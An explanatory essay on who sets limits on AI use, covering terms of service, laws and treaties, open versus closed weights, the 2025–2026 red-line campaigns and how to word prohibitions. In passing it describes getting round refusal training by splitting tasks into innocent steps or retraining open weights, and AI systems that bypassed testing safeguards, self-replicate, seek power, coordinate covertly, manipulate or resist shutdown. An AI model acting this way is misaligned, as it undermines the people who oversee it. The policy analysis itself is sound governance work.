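# Who decides which uses of AI are acceptable, and how AI safety institutes could help

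## What a limit on the use of AI is, and who can set one

A limit on the use of AI is a rule that forbids people from doing something with an AI system, whether or not the system can do it. Companies that build AI put such rules in their terms of service, legislatures pass them as laws, governments negotiate them when they buy AI, and states sometimes agree on them by treaty. The rules overlap and often differ, so a company may refuse a request that the law allows. They affect many people, since almost a billion used general-purpose AI in their daily lives by the start of 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

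The owner of an online shop might ask an AI to find security flaws in the shop's software in order to repair them, while an intruder might ask the same thing in order to break in. The two may type identical words and get identical answers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), from OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of this difficulty, and concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered people doing honest security work. Knowledge or tools that serve legitimate and harmful purposes equally well are called dual-use.

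In criminal law, whether entering a computer system is an offence depends on the owner's permission. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025 edition), a treaty from 2001, requires the states that join it to make it a crime to enter a system "without right". Entry that the owner has authorised, for instance to test the system's defences, is not a crime. For tools, the drafters considered banning only devices made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also rejected covering every device, including lawful ones, which would have left the holder's intent as the only test. Their compromise covers devices designed or adapted primarily for committing an offence, and it also requires criminal intent. Under that wording, a general-purpose AI model would seldom count as a forbidden tool, since its maker did not design it primarily for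 breaking into computers.

### Why the maker cannot list the uses

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its maker sells it.

These models are general because of how developers build them. Developers feed a very large amount of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units until the model performs well on its training task. Nobody programs the model to translate a contract or find a bug in software. It develops such abilities from the data, and new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers therefore learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and customers then find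 uses that the tests did not cover.

This disrupts a common method of regulating products. For ordinary AI systems, the EU AI Act relies on an "intended purpose", the use that the maker specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software that looks for tumours in X-ray images has such a purpose, and a regulator can ask what might go wrong when a hospital uses it that way. A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes that such systems are poor targets for regulation because their uses carry different risks and share no regulatory objective, so rules aimed at the model end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Sector-specific rules already govern many of these uses.

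That argument is strongest for harms specific to one field, such as bad medical advice, and weaker for dangers that a model can bring into every product built on it. European legislators had the second kind in mind when they wrote a separate definition of "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and can spread through the whole chain of companies using them.

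### From developer to user

There are usually several parties between a model and the person it helps or harms. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user puts it to use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds a recipient, who experiences the results but had no part in producing them. In the security example, a small firm might build a code-checking service on another company's model and sell it to the online shop. The shop is the user, and the shoppers whose card details it stores are recipients.

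The EU AI Act divides the chain differently. It calls the developer a "provider" and a firm that builds a model into its own system a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The shop that runs the checking service on its own code is therefore a deployer under the Act, but a user in the more common sense.

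A limit can apply at several points along this chain, starting with training. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse certain requests. Leaving material out seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour. In a dual-use field, it also prevents legitimate uses, because a model trained without material on software flaws can't help the shop either. Refusal training is more selective, but people get round it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models' safeguards. One technique is to break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent.

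Controlling access gives a developer another way to distinguish legitimate users from attackers. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can decide who may use it, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's response can depend on who is asking. When OpenAI asked its standard model for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly documented flaw, the model declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With the access that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, the same model built the demonstration but still would not try the attack on a live outside system. OpenAI offers GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for that step to a smaller group under stricter checks.

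OpenAI trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber chiefly to refuse fewer requests than the ordinary model, and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. In effect, the company adopted the treaty's distinction between authorised and unauthorised testing, with its own staff and software deciding who counts as authorised. Its Daybreak programme similarly offers one level of access for defensive work and another for advanced, authorised testing. Applicants must supply extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these checks to stop all misuse.

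The deployer can further limit how the model is used in its product, usually through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of a developer that tells its model to be a helpful assistant and a deployer that tells it to provide healthy recipes. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the developer's instructions above the deployer's, and the deployer's above the user's. A deployer can also filter inputs and outputs, or restrict what the system can access. The code-checking firm, for example, could accept only programs that customers have shown to be theirs.

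Finally, contracts and criminal law apply directly to the user. These rules work mostly by deterrence, since they are enforced after someone has broken them. They can still do some good without much policing, because most people and companies mean no harm and may follow a clear rule once they know about it.

No party in the chain from developer to user has full information about how an AI system is built and used. The developer often does not know which products use its model, the deployer may not know the model's weaknesses, and the user often does not know which instructions shape the answers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* therefore concludes that a law placing every duty on one party would make that party liable for things it can neither know nor control.

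### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the connection strengths that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers send requests to the model through a chat window or from their own software. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, though some developers attach conditions to the download. A few also publish the training data and code.

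Publishing the weights removes the access point. The developer cannot vet the people who run the model on their own machines, see what they ask or recall the copies. Further training can remove the model's refusal training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this much easier with open weights. A deployer's system prompt and filters apply only to people who use that deployer's product, so the intruder in the example would use another product or run the model directly.

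Some points of control remain. Material that a developer left out of the training data is hard to add later. The same report cites research in which such filtering withstood hostile retraining ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. Websites that host models can delete versions altered for harmful purposes, which stops casual abusers better than determined ones. The licence still formally applies, and the user is still subject to criminal law.

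Open weights also have benefits, and a rule against them would restrict many people who have done nothing wrong. Researchers can examine the model independently. Smaller firms and poorer countries can adapt it to their own needs, including languages that the large companies neglect. A hospital can run it without sending patient records to anyone else.

How much a limit on access achieves therefore depends partly on how soon an open model can do the same work. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, vetting the users of a closed model gives defenders only about that long to repair their software. An open model released in one country can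 also weaken limits in others, because people anywhere can download it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries have an interest in managing together.

### Four kinds of rule-maker

Developers make rules by contract, which lawyers call private ordering. Kevin Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), describes the usual instrument, an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may not do with a model and becomes binding when the developer writes it into its terms of service or the model's licence. A developer can punish a breach by restricting or closing the customer's account. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, point out that developers often pass their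 terms down through deployers to users, and that consumers have generally had to accept such online terms unread and without any chance to negotiate. Their article opens with a line from the writer Cory Doctorow, who contrasts rules made in public by accountable officials with "rules made in private by shareholder-accountable executives".

A government can also shape the rules as a customer. Large buyers can negotiate their own terms. Klyman warns that a company in an industry which the published policy excludes may privately obtain a more permissive contract, leaving regulators and the public with a false picture of how people use the model. Governments buy on a larger scale than most customers, including for armies and police forces. A government may press for a lawful-use clause, which lets the customer use the model for any purpose the law permits. If the developer agrees, its own list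 of forbidden uses no longer binds that customer.

Legislatures make laws, which bind people whether or not they have agreed to them. A law can forbid a use outright, or it can require companies to enforce limits on their customers. China's interim measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, required providers to act against customers who use their services for illegal activities, with warnings, restrictions or suspension. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the act's duties on deployers narrow, because they address specific forms of misuse and do not require deployers to anticipate new ones.

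States can also set a limit together, and the cybercrime convention shows how this usually works. Each state that joins promises to create the agreed offences in its own law, and offenders are punished under that law, not under the treaty. The Council of Europe's commentary explains that the aim is a common minimum, so that offenders cannot simply move to a country with laxer rules. However, the text contains only what all the negotiators could accept. They failed to agree on a ban on distributing racist propaganda by computer, which some delegations opposed on grounds of free expression, and left the subject to a separate protocol.

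An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, though some now have other names. It can give any of the four rule-makers evidence from its tests about what a model can do and how well the model's safeguards work.

The right to limit uses of AI and the means to enforce those limits rarely belong to the same body. The developer of a closed model can stop a request as soon as someone types it, but no electorate chose its executives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no established mechanism for checking, before a release, a developer's judgement of how much risk is acceptable. A parliament has a much better claim to decide for everyone in its territory, but it does not see the requests, and the courts usually act after the harm has happened. A treaty can apply across borders, but only as far as the states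 that sign it are willing to enforce it at home. The dispute over acceptable uses of AI is therefore about who may decide, by what right, and how they can enforce the decision.

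## Why policy gatherings call for agreed limits

Since 2023, governments, scientists and campaigners have met repeatedly to ask for international limits on AI. Many of them call such a limit a red line, meaning a prohibition on a use of AI, or on something an AI system does, that applies regardless of the benefits. The broadest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

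The case for agreement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, so a country cannot protect its people by regulating only at home.
2. Competition between companies and between states rewards whoever takes the least care.
3. People will trust AI, and adopt it widely, only if firm limits rule out the worst uses.
4. States should therefore agree on a common minimum, which each may exceed in its own law.

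### How well the premises hold

The claim about borders is easy to support for some dangers. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread wherever people travel, and an attacker can break into a foreign hospital's computers without leaving home. Other harms stay inside one country. If a court lets an AI system choose a prison sentence, that country's own parliament can stop it. The claim therefore supports a short list of shared prohibitions rather than a common rule for everything people object to. Even for harms that do cross borders, states may sometimes need only to help each other catch offenders, as they do under the cybercrime convention, though this does little good where the damage would be too large to undo.

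The campaign's organisers worry that companies will move to whichever country has the weakest rules. Experts at the Athens Roundtable, a policy conference held in London in December 2025, warned that a company may withdraw its service from a country with strict limits, or threaten to, until the government gives way. Competition between states is a harder problem. Even if two rivals would both rather give up a dangerous military use of AI together than have both pursue it, they may still go ahead if each fears being the only one to give it up. A treaty can help only if each side can check what the other is doing, because otherwise that fear remains.

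Competition can also encourage caution. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere, and a bank may pay more for a careful supplier. Rivalry makes an agreement useful, but it also makes one hard to reach. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis could bring governments to coordinate. It describes international institutions without enforcement power and member states that disagree radically about how important AI will be. A government that expects modest effects from AI has little reason to spend money or call in diplomatic favours to limit it.

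The campaign answers by citing past arms treaties. States negotiated the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, despite deep mutual distrust. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. Smaller countries and civil society groups produced a ban on landmines even though the largest military powers did not join.

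These precedents are uneven. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The landmine treaty could achieve much without the great powers because the countries that joined had their own mines to destroy. But a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI models. A coalition without the United States and China could forbid certain uses on its own territory but could not decide how those companies train their models.

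The premise about trust has the least evidence behind it, and governments tend to assert it in declarations without citing any. People already use general-purpose AI on a vast scale without international limits. People can use a product without trusting it, and a power company will want firmer assurances than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. But a national law could supply those assurances, so trust is a reason to have limits but only a weak reason to make them international.

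### Whether existing law is enough

Much of what the campaigners want to forbid is already illegal. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban these weapons regardless of the tools used to make them, and require member states to apply the bans to people on their territory. Several participants in Athens feared that new negotiations might produce weaker rules, so they preferred to extend the existing prohibitions to AI through litigation and international court rulings. Some likewise thought that limits on autonomous weapons should follow from the existing law of war.

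This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. Existing law applies to anyone who makes a nerve agent, but it is much less clear about what safeguards a company owes when its model answers questions from millions of strangers, and no weapons treaty deals with a model that resists being shut down. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Those efforts would mainly need to address the duties of developers and the behaviour of AI systems. For many criminal uses, better enforcement of existing law might achieve as much as a new treaty.

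### Whether a vague agreement is worse than none

A vague agreement lets governments claim to have dealt with a danger and companies claim to comply without changing anything. It may also become the most that anyone asks for later. The campaign describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, and sees this as an advantage. But wording that every state can accept may restrain none of them. Participants in Athens warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification, and that national exemptions and corporate lobbying could weaken even a good text.

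The usual defence of loose texts is that they help produce precise ones later. The same participants credited the AI summits with building political momentum and shared expectations before anyone had settled the technical and legal questions. The texts since 2023 allow a rough test of that defence.

### From Bletchley to the Global Call

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that many of the risks are international. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks and accepted that their policies might differ, but the declaration did not prohibit anything.

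Scientists went further in March 2024, when researchers from China and the West, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed specific red lines for AI systems. Under their statement, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. No system should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Nor should a system consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. The scientists could not bind any government, but they showed that experts from rival countries could agree on specific wording.

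Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. These would mark the point at which the risk from a model becomes severe unless someone reduces it. As examples, the ministers named models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the same summit, leading AI companies promised to define their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

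The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. The United States and Britain declined to sign even its general statement.

The Global Call followed in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of its competitor Anthropic, as well as prominent Chinese academics and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The campaign offers examples of red lines, such as not letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but it doesn't endorse any particular one and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The nuclear example has unusual support, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions. The other examples are difficult to word precisely.

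The organisers want a future treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across countries.

The campaign set two different goals for 2026. The signed appeal calls for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of the year. The organisers' more modest plan is for governments to endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February and for the UN dialogue in Geneva in July to define a fuller list. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would open talks on a treaty. Even if every step had succeeded, negotiators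 would only have been starting work by the appeal's deadline for enforcement.

### The Athens Roundtable session

The most detailed published attempt to say what the red lines should be came from a closed session at the Athens Roundtable on 4 December 2025. The Future Society organised the wider conference with the OECD and UNESCO, and its *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) reports that 140 people attended. In the closed session, 76 experts from 16 countries worked in small groups. They came from governments, AI companies, universities, civil society and national AI safety institutes. The organisers asked them which risks nobody should permit, and how a prohibition could be defined and enforced.

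Their answers fell into seven domains, which The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes in detail. The table lists the main limits participants discussed in each domain and the difficulties they saw.

| Domain | Limits discussed | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | No encouragement of self-harm or violence; no release of systems with superhuman powers of persuasion; no ability to generate child sexual abuse material | Proving that a system caused a psychological harm; bans may restrict children's freedom of expression and access to useful tutoring |
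| Loss of control | No systems that update their own weights in real time; no access to the hardware they run on or to large financial services; no covert coordination between systems | AI already helps to improve AI, so any threshold looks arbitrary; a universal rule needs the United States and China |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | No information or instructions that help malicious actors develop such weapons | Rivalry between major powers blocks new treaties |
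| Offensive cyber capabilities | No models capable of hidden communication; strict limits on access to sensitive data and infrastructure | Existing safeguards may not cover the new risks |
| Control of critical infrastructure | AI may recommend actions in power, water or finance, but a human must carry them out or approve them | Slow adoption has economic and social costs |
| Autonomous weapons and military escalation | No attack on human targets without meaningful human control; no AI able to launch nuclear weapons | A human may approve the machine's choices without examining them |
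| Human rights and justice | No AI-decided criminal sanctions; no political surveillance; a right to challenge decisions | Companies may invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision |

The Future Society cautions that these limits drew notable support but not full consensus. Several participants objected to the industry's demand for quantifiable proof before anyone acts on manipulation. The effects of manipulation vary from person to person and often appear late, so these participants feared that under this standard the harm would never be addressed. Others worried that broad bans meant to protect children would keep them from learning to live with a technology they will encounter everywhere.

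The cyber entry in the table also has a gap. Participants listed the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws as an unacceptable risk, yet the prohibitions they discussed under that heading deal with hidden communication and access to data. The dual-use problem may explain this, since defenders also search for flaws.

Participants agreed more about method. They broadly preferred gradual harmonisation to waiting for an ambitious treaty, because they expected governments competing over AI to avoid binding constraints. Governments could write red lines into their purchasing rules, financing conditions and sector regulations. They could also adapt model laws to local conditions and coordinate enforcement of existing data protection, consumer and competition law. Participants strongly supported requiring independent outsiders to test models before release, and some discussed licensing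 private verifiers to do this.

They wanted to divide the work among existing institutions:

- The OECD would develop shared vocabulary and ways of comparing how countries enforce their limits.
- AI safety institutes would turn red lines on advanced capabilities, such as self-improvement, into workable thresholds.
- International standards bodies would translate red lines into technical requirements.
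- The Council of Europe would champion due process and the right to challenge decisions.
- UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, would draft model laws for countries to adopt.
- Civil society organisations would gather evidence and keep up public attention.

This division is realistic in that it does not require a new treaty, but it leaves open who would settle a disagreement between two of these bodies or deal with a country that ignored them all.

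The session is evidence of what well-informed people thought feasible, but weaker evidence of a global consensus. The organisers chose the participants and had launched the Global Call only that September. Outsiders know the discussion through the organisers' anonymised summary. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six domains came up independently at each workshop across five countries, but the same campaign convened those workshops. The six domains do not include critical infrastructure or human rights, two of the seven Athens domains.

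### What governments signed in 2026

The steps the campaign had hoped for did not follow. Its own account of the India summit mentions a workshop held alongside it, but no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. The UN dialogue planned for July did not settle the matter either. On 7 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines. He complained to the Human Rights Council that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Türk also wanted independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

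Two weeks later, a group of national leaders published a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces in full. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The leaders pointed to recent cases in which AI systems had bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world computer systems without permission. They called on companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They did not propose any thresholds, so the institution would first have to identify them.

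The first list of signatories included the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on it. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports three positions from speeches that same week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. US President Trump dismissed international control over AI as a "globalist scheme". He said his government would encourage the technology instead of restricting it, though he also promised to watch it closely. President Macron of France wanted every region to build its own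 AI industry and the capacity to audit models, so that it need not depend on a few private companies.

Macron then hosted the meeting that produced the year's most concrete text. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Stanciuc's press report, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), gives a different count of six countries and ten companies. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

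The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. National institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the declaration gives this network a role in making test results more comparable across countries.

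The Paris text does not list any forbidden uses. It names dangerous misuse and loss of control as priorities for testing, but does not specify a test result that would stop a release. Some promises are also heavily qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy by carrying on as before. The September appeal, which no company had to sign, asked for mandatory testing. CeSIA, which co-organised that appeal, complained that the Paris text has no means of enforcement.

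Paris gives mixed support to the idea that vague agreements become more precise over time. Its signatories made more specific promises about shutdown, reporting and publication than the governments at Bletchley had. On where the limits lie, they went no further than the ministers in Seoul, who had at least planned to define shared thresholds. Paris also had fewer signatories. China and the United States had both signed at Bletchley, where the text committed them to very little.

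Countries with smaller AI industries have raised a different concern, which is access to the technology. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that they also proposed shared regional pools of computing power. The summit's formal call to action included a request for more investment in the Global South's capacity to build AI. Governments with little access to AI may see an agreement that only restricts it as a way for the leading countries to preserve their lead.

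### What remains of the 2026 goal

By early December 2026, an agreement within the year was out of reach. None of the year's texts described here contains an enforceable list of red lines, and none opens treaty negotiations, so the organisers' more modest plan has failed too. The main advocates have pushed back their deadlines. In Barbados, Guterres gave states another year to develop a framework, which Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes as globally inclusive and meant to keep humanity in control of the technology.

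Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it. People should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

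Most of these are conditions for using AI safely rather than prohibitions, and the one about human control may be the hardest to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore sign the compact in good faith and be unable to show that a model meets it.

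Choosing the G20 does address the main weakness of the Paris Declaration, because the United States and China are both members. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of both countries. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. The group's summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December may give an early indication of how they will respond. Before the summit, the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

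## What exactly is being forbidden: uses, behaviours or capabilities

The experts at the Athens Roundtable discussed ruling out political surveillance, covert coordination between AI systems, and any ability to generate child sexual abuse material. The first limit is on a use, because people carry out the surveillance. The second is on a behaviour, because the systems themselves coordinate, possibly against their operators' wishes. The third is on a capability, because a model can have the ability to generate such material even if no one ever asks it to.

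A limit on a use of AI binds deployers and users. To show that someone broke it, an investigator needs evidence of what they did and often why they did it. Most of this evidence appears only after the violation. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on AI, therefore expects governments to enforce such limits mainly by punishing violations.

A limit on an AI system's behaviour binds its developer and deployer. Evidence of whether the system stays within the limit comes from running it many times in varied situations and from records of what it does after release. For such limits, the council members suggest combining design requirements with later penalties, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

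A limit on a capability mainly binds the developer, and it can apply before any customer has used the model. Testers switch off the safeguards to measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. A model can fail such a test without having harmed anyone.

Lawmakers have mostly limited uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no developer of the most capable models, including the European Union, Brazil, India and Japan. Leaving out defence, it found 127 prohibitions in laws, bills and official guidance. Of these, 90 address uses, 24 address capabilities and 13 address outcomes, meaning harmful results regardless of the system's design or anyone's intent. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities.

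### Surveillance in three versions

The wording of a limit on surveillance in public places changes who has to obey it and what remains legal.

| Version of the rule | An example of what it forbids | An example of what it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Use: nobody may use AI for mass surveillance of public places | A police force identifies everyone who passes a city's cameras | A company sells a model that could do this, and the city uses it to count pedestrians |
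| Behaviour: an AI system must never track people in public, whoever asks | A household's AI agent follows the neighbours' movements to find out who steals parcels | Police track people with software that contains no AI |
| Capability: no model may be able to recognise and follow individuals across camera footage | A developer releases such a model to rescue teams looking for a missing child | Police use AI to track people through phone location records |

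The versions about use and behaviour follow examples in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website that supports the Global Call. The article's behavioural version requires systems to be "unable" to conduct public surveillance, which sounds like a limit on capability. But with most current models, a developer would meet it by training the model to refuse, and the underlying ability would remain. If the model is open-weight, someone could remove the refusal training and use that ability.

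Forbidding the capability would block the most legitimate uses, because recognising people in video also helps rescue teams and blind users. It would still leave the police free to use other methods. A limit on use addresses the police more directly, and a legislature can add exceptions, for instance when a court approves the search for a kidnapped child. It works less well when nobody has decided to watch anyone. The council members at the World Economic Forum give the example of an AI agent that spies through webcams because this helps it complete a legitimate request. Only a limit on behaviour addresses that directly, so a government worried about both cases would need to limit behaviour as well as use.

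### Red lines and risk thresholds

A red line prohibits something whatever its benefits, while a risk threshold marks the point at which extra duties begin. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) connects red lines with the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of managing them. The Seoul ministers were referring to thresholds.

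Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. Under a threshold, the developer must add safeguards and show that they work, and may then release the model. Under a red line on the capability, the developer may not release the model, however good the safeguards are. Under a red line on the use, the developer may release the model, but anyone who uses it to make a weapon commits an offence, whatever their reason.

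A red line leaves no room for weighing benefits, so it suits acts that have almost none, such as generating child sexual abuse material, which no purpose makes acceptable. Many dangerous capabilities also have legitimate uses, and a threshold usually suits these better. A ban on models that can find software flaws, for example, would take the tool away from defenders as well as attackers. But thresholds rely on safeguards that people get round, and on developers who have a commercial reason to call those safeguards adequate. Where a mistake could be irreversible, this is a good argument for withholding the model, as a red line would, until someone other than the developer has confirmed that the safeguards hold.

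Strict wording also has little effect if nobody is looking for violations. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 specify no way of detecting violations. Many are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or reputational damage. Conditional bans are more often part of regulatory systems that already have a supervisor.

### Narrowing the grey area

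*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends defining a red line by first fixing one boundary where the behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable. Policymakers and experts then work through the cases in between until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. After that, developers have to prove that their systems stay within the line, and those who cannot must redesign them.

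The method works fairly well for self-replication. It is clearly acceptable for an AI agent to install a second copy of itself on a company server when an engineer tells it to, and clearly unacceptable for it to copy its weights to a rented machine that nobody at the company knows about. In a less clear case, an agent might open another session of the same model on the developer's computers to share the work. Drafters could allow this, since no weights have moved and the operator can close both sessions. In another, an agent with a general instruction to add servers when traffic is heavy might put a copy of itself on one of them. Drafters could require a person to approve each new location. The rule would then be that a system must not copy its weights to any machine that an authorised person has not approved for that purpose.

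An inspector could check whether an AI system had copied itself without approval, because copying leaves files and network records, and a company can keep its approvals in writing. The article also counts a system that improves itself without approval as self-replicating. Unapproved self-improvement is much harder to define, since AI already helps to improve AI.

Power-seeking is even harder to define. The Beijing scientists wanted no system to increase its own power "unduly". The article suggests a more specific test: whether an action gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". An agent that installs a free program to convert files has slightly increased its capabilities, and nobody would object. One that secretly creates an administrator account for itself has clearly gone too far. It is less clear how to judge an agent that uses its research budget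 to rent more computing power, or one that manages investments and so controls more money whenever it does its job well. Money, computing power and access are useful for almost any goal, so obedient and disobedient systems may take the same steps to get them. More examples would not remove the ambiguity, because the answer depends on how much authority the operator meant to give.

The article also suggests adding a list of special cases. A rule could forbid a system from creating accounts, raising its own permissions or spending money without approval. Inspectors could test for each of these, but the list would miss any way of gaining power that its drafters had not thought of.

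Forbidding manipulation requires distinguishing it from rational persuasion, a distinction the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls contentious in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. A chatbot that gives a smoker accurate figures about lung cancer is acceptable, and one that invents a sick relative to get money from a pensioner is not. A companion app that tells a lonely user how much it will miss them is hard to classify.

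The EU AI Act adds the question of whether a technique "materially" distorts someone's behaviour. To answer that, an investigator has to know what the person would have done otherwise. An experiment can measure the average difference in choices between people who talked to a chatbot and people who did not, but it cannot show whether the chatbot changed a particular person's decision. A large effect does not prove manipulation either, since an honest warning about a gas leak should change nearly everyone's behaviour. Investigators therefore have to judge the method of persuasion separately, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

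### When intent decides

Some requests are acceptable from one person and dangerous from another. Neither a model nor a regulator can observe intent directly, so a workable rule often has to rely on something that people can check instead.

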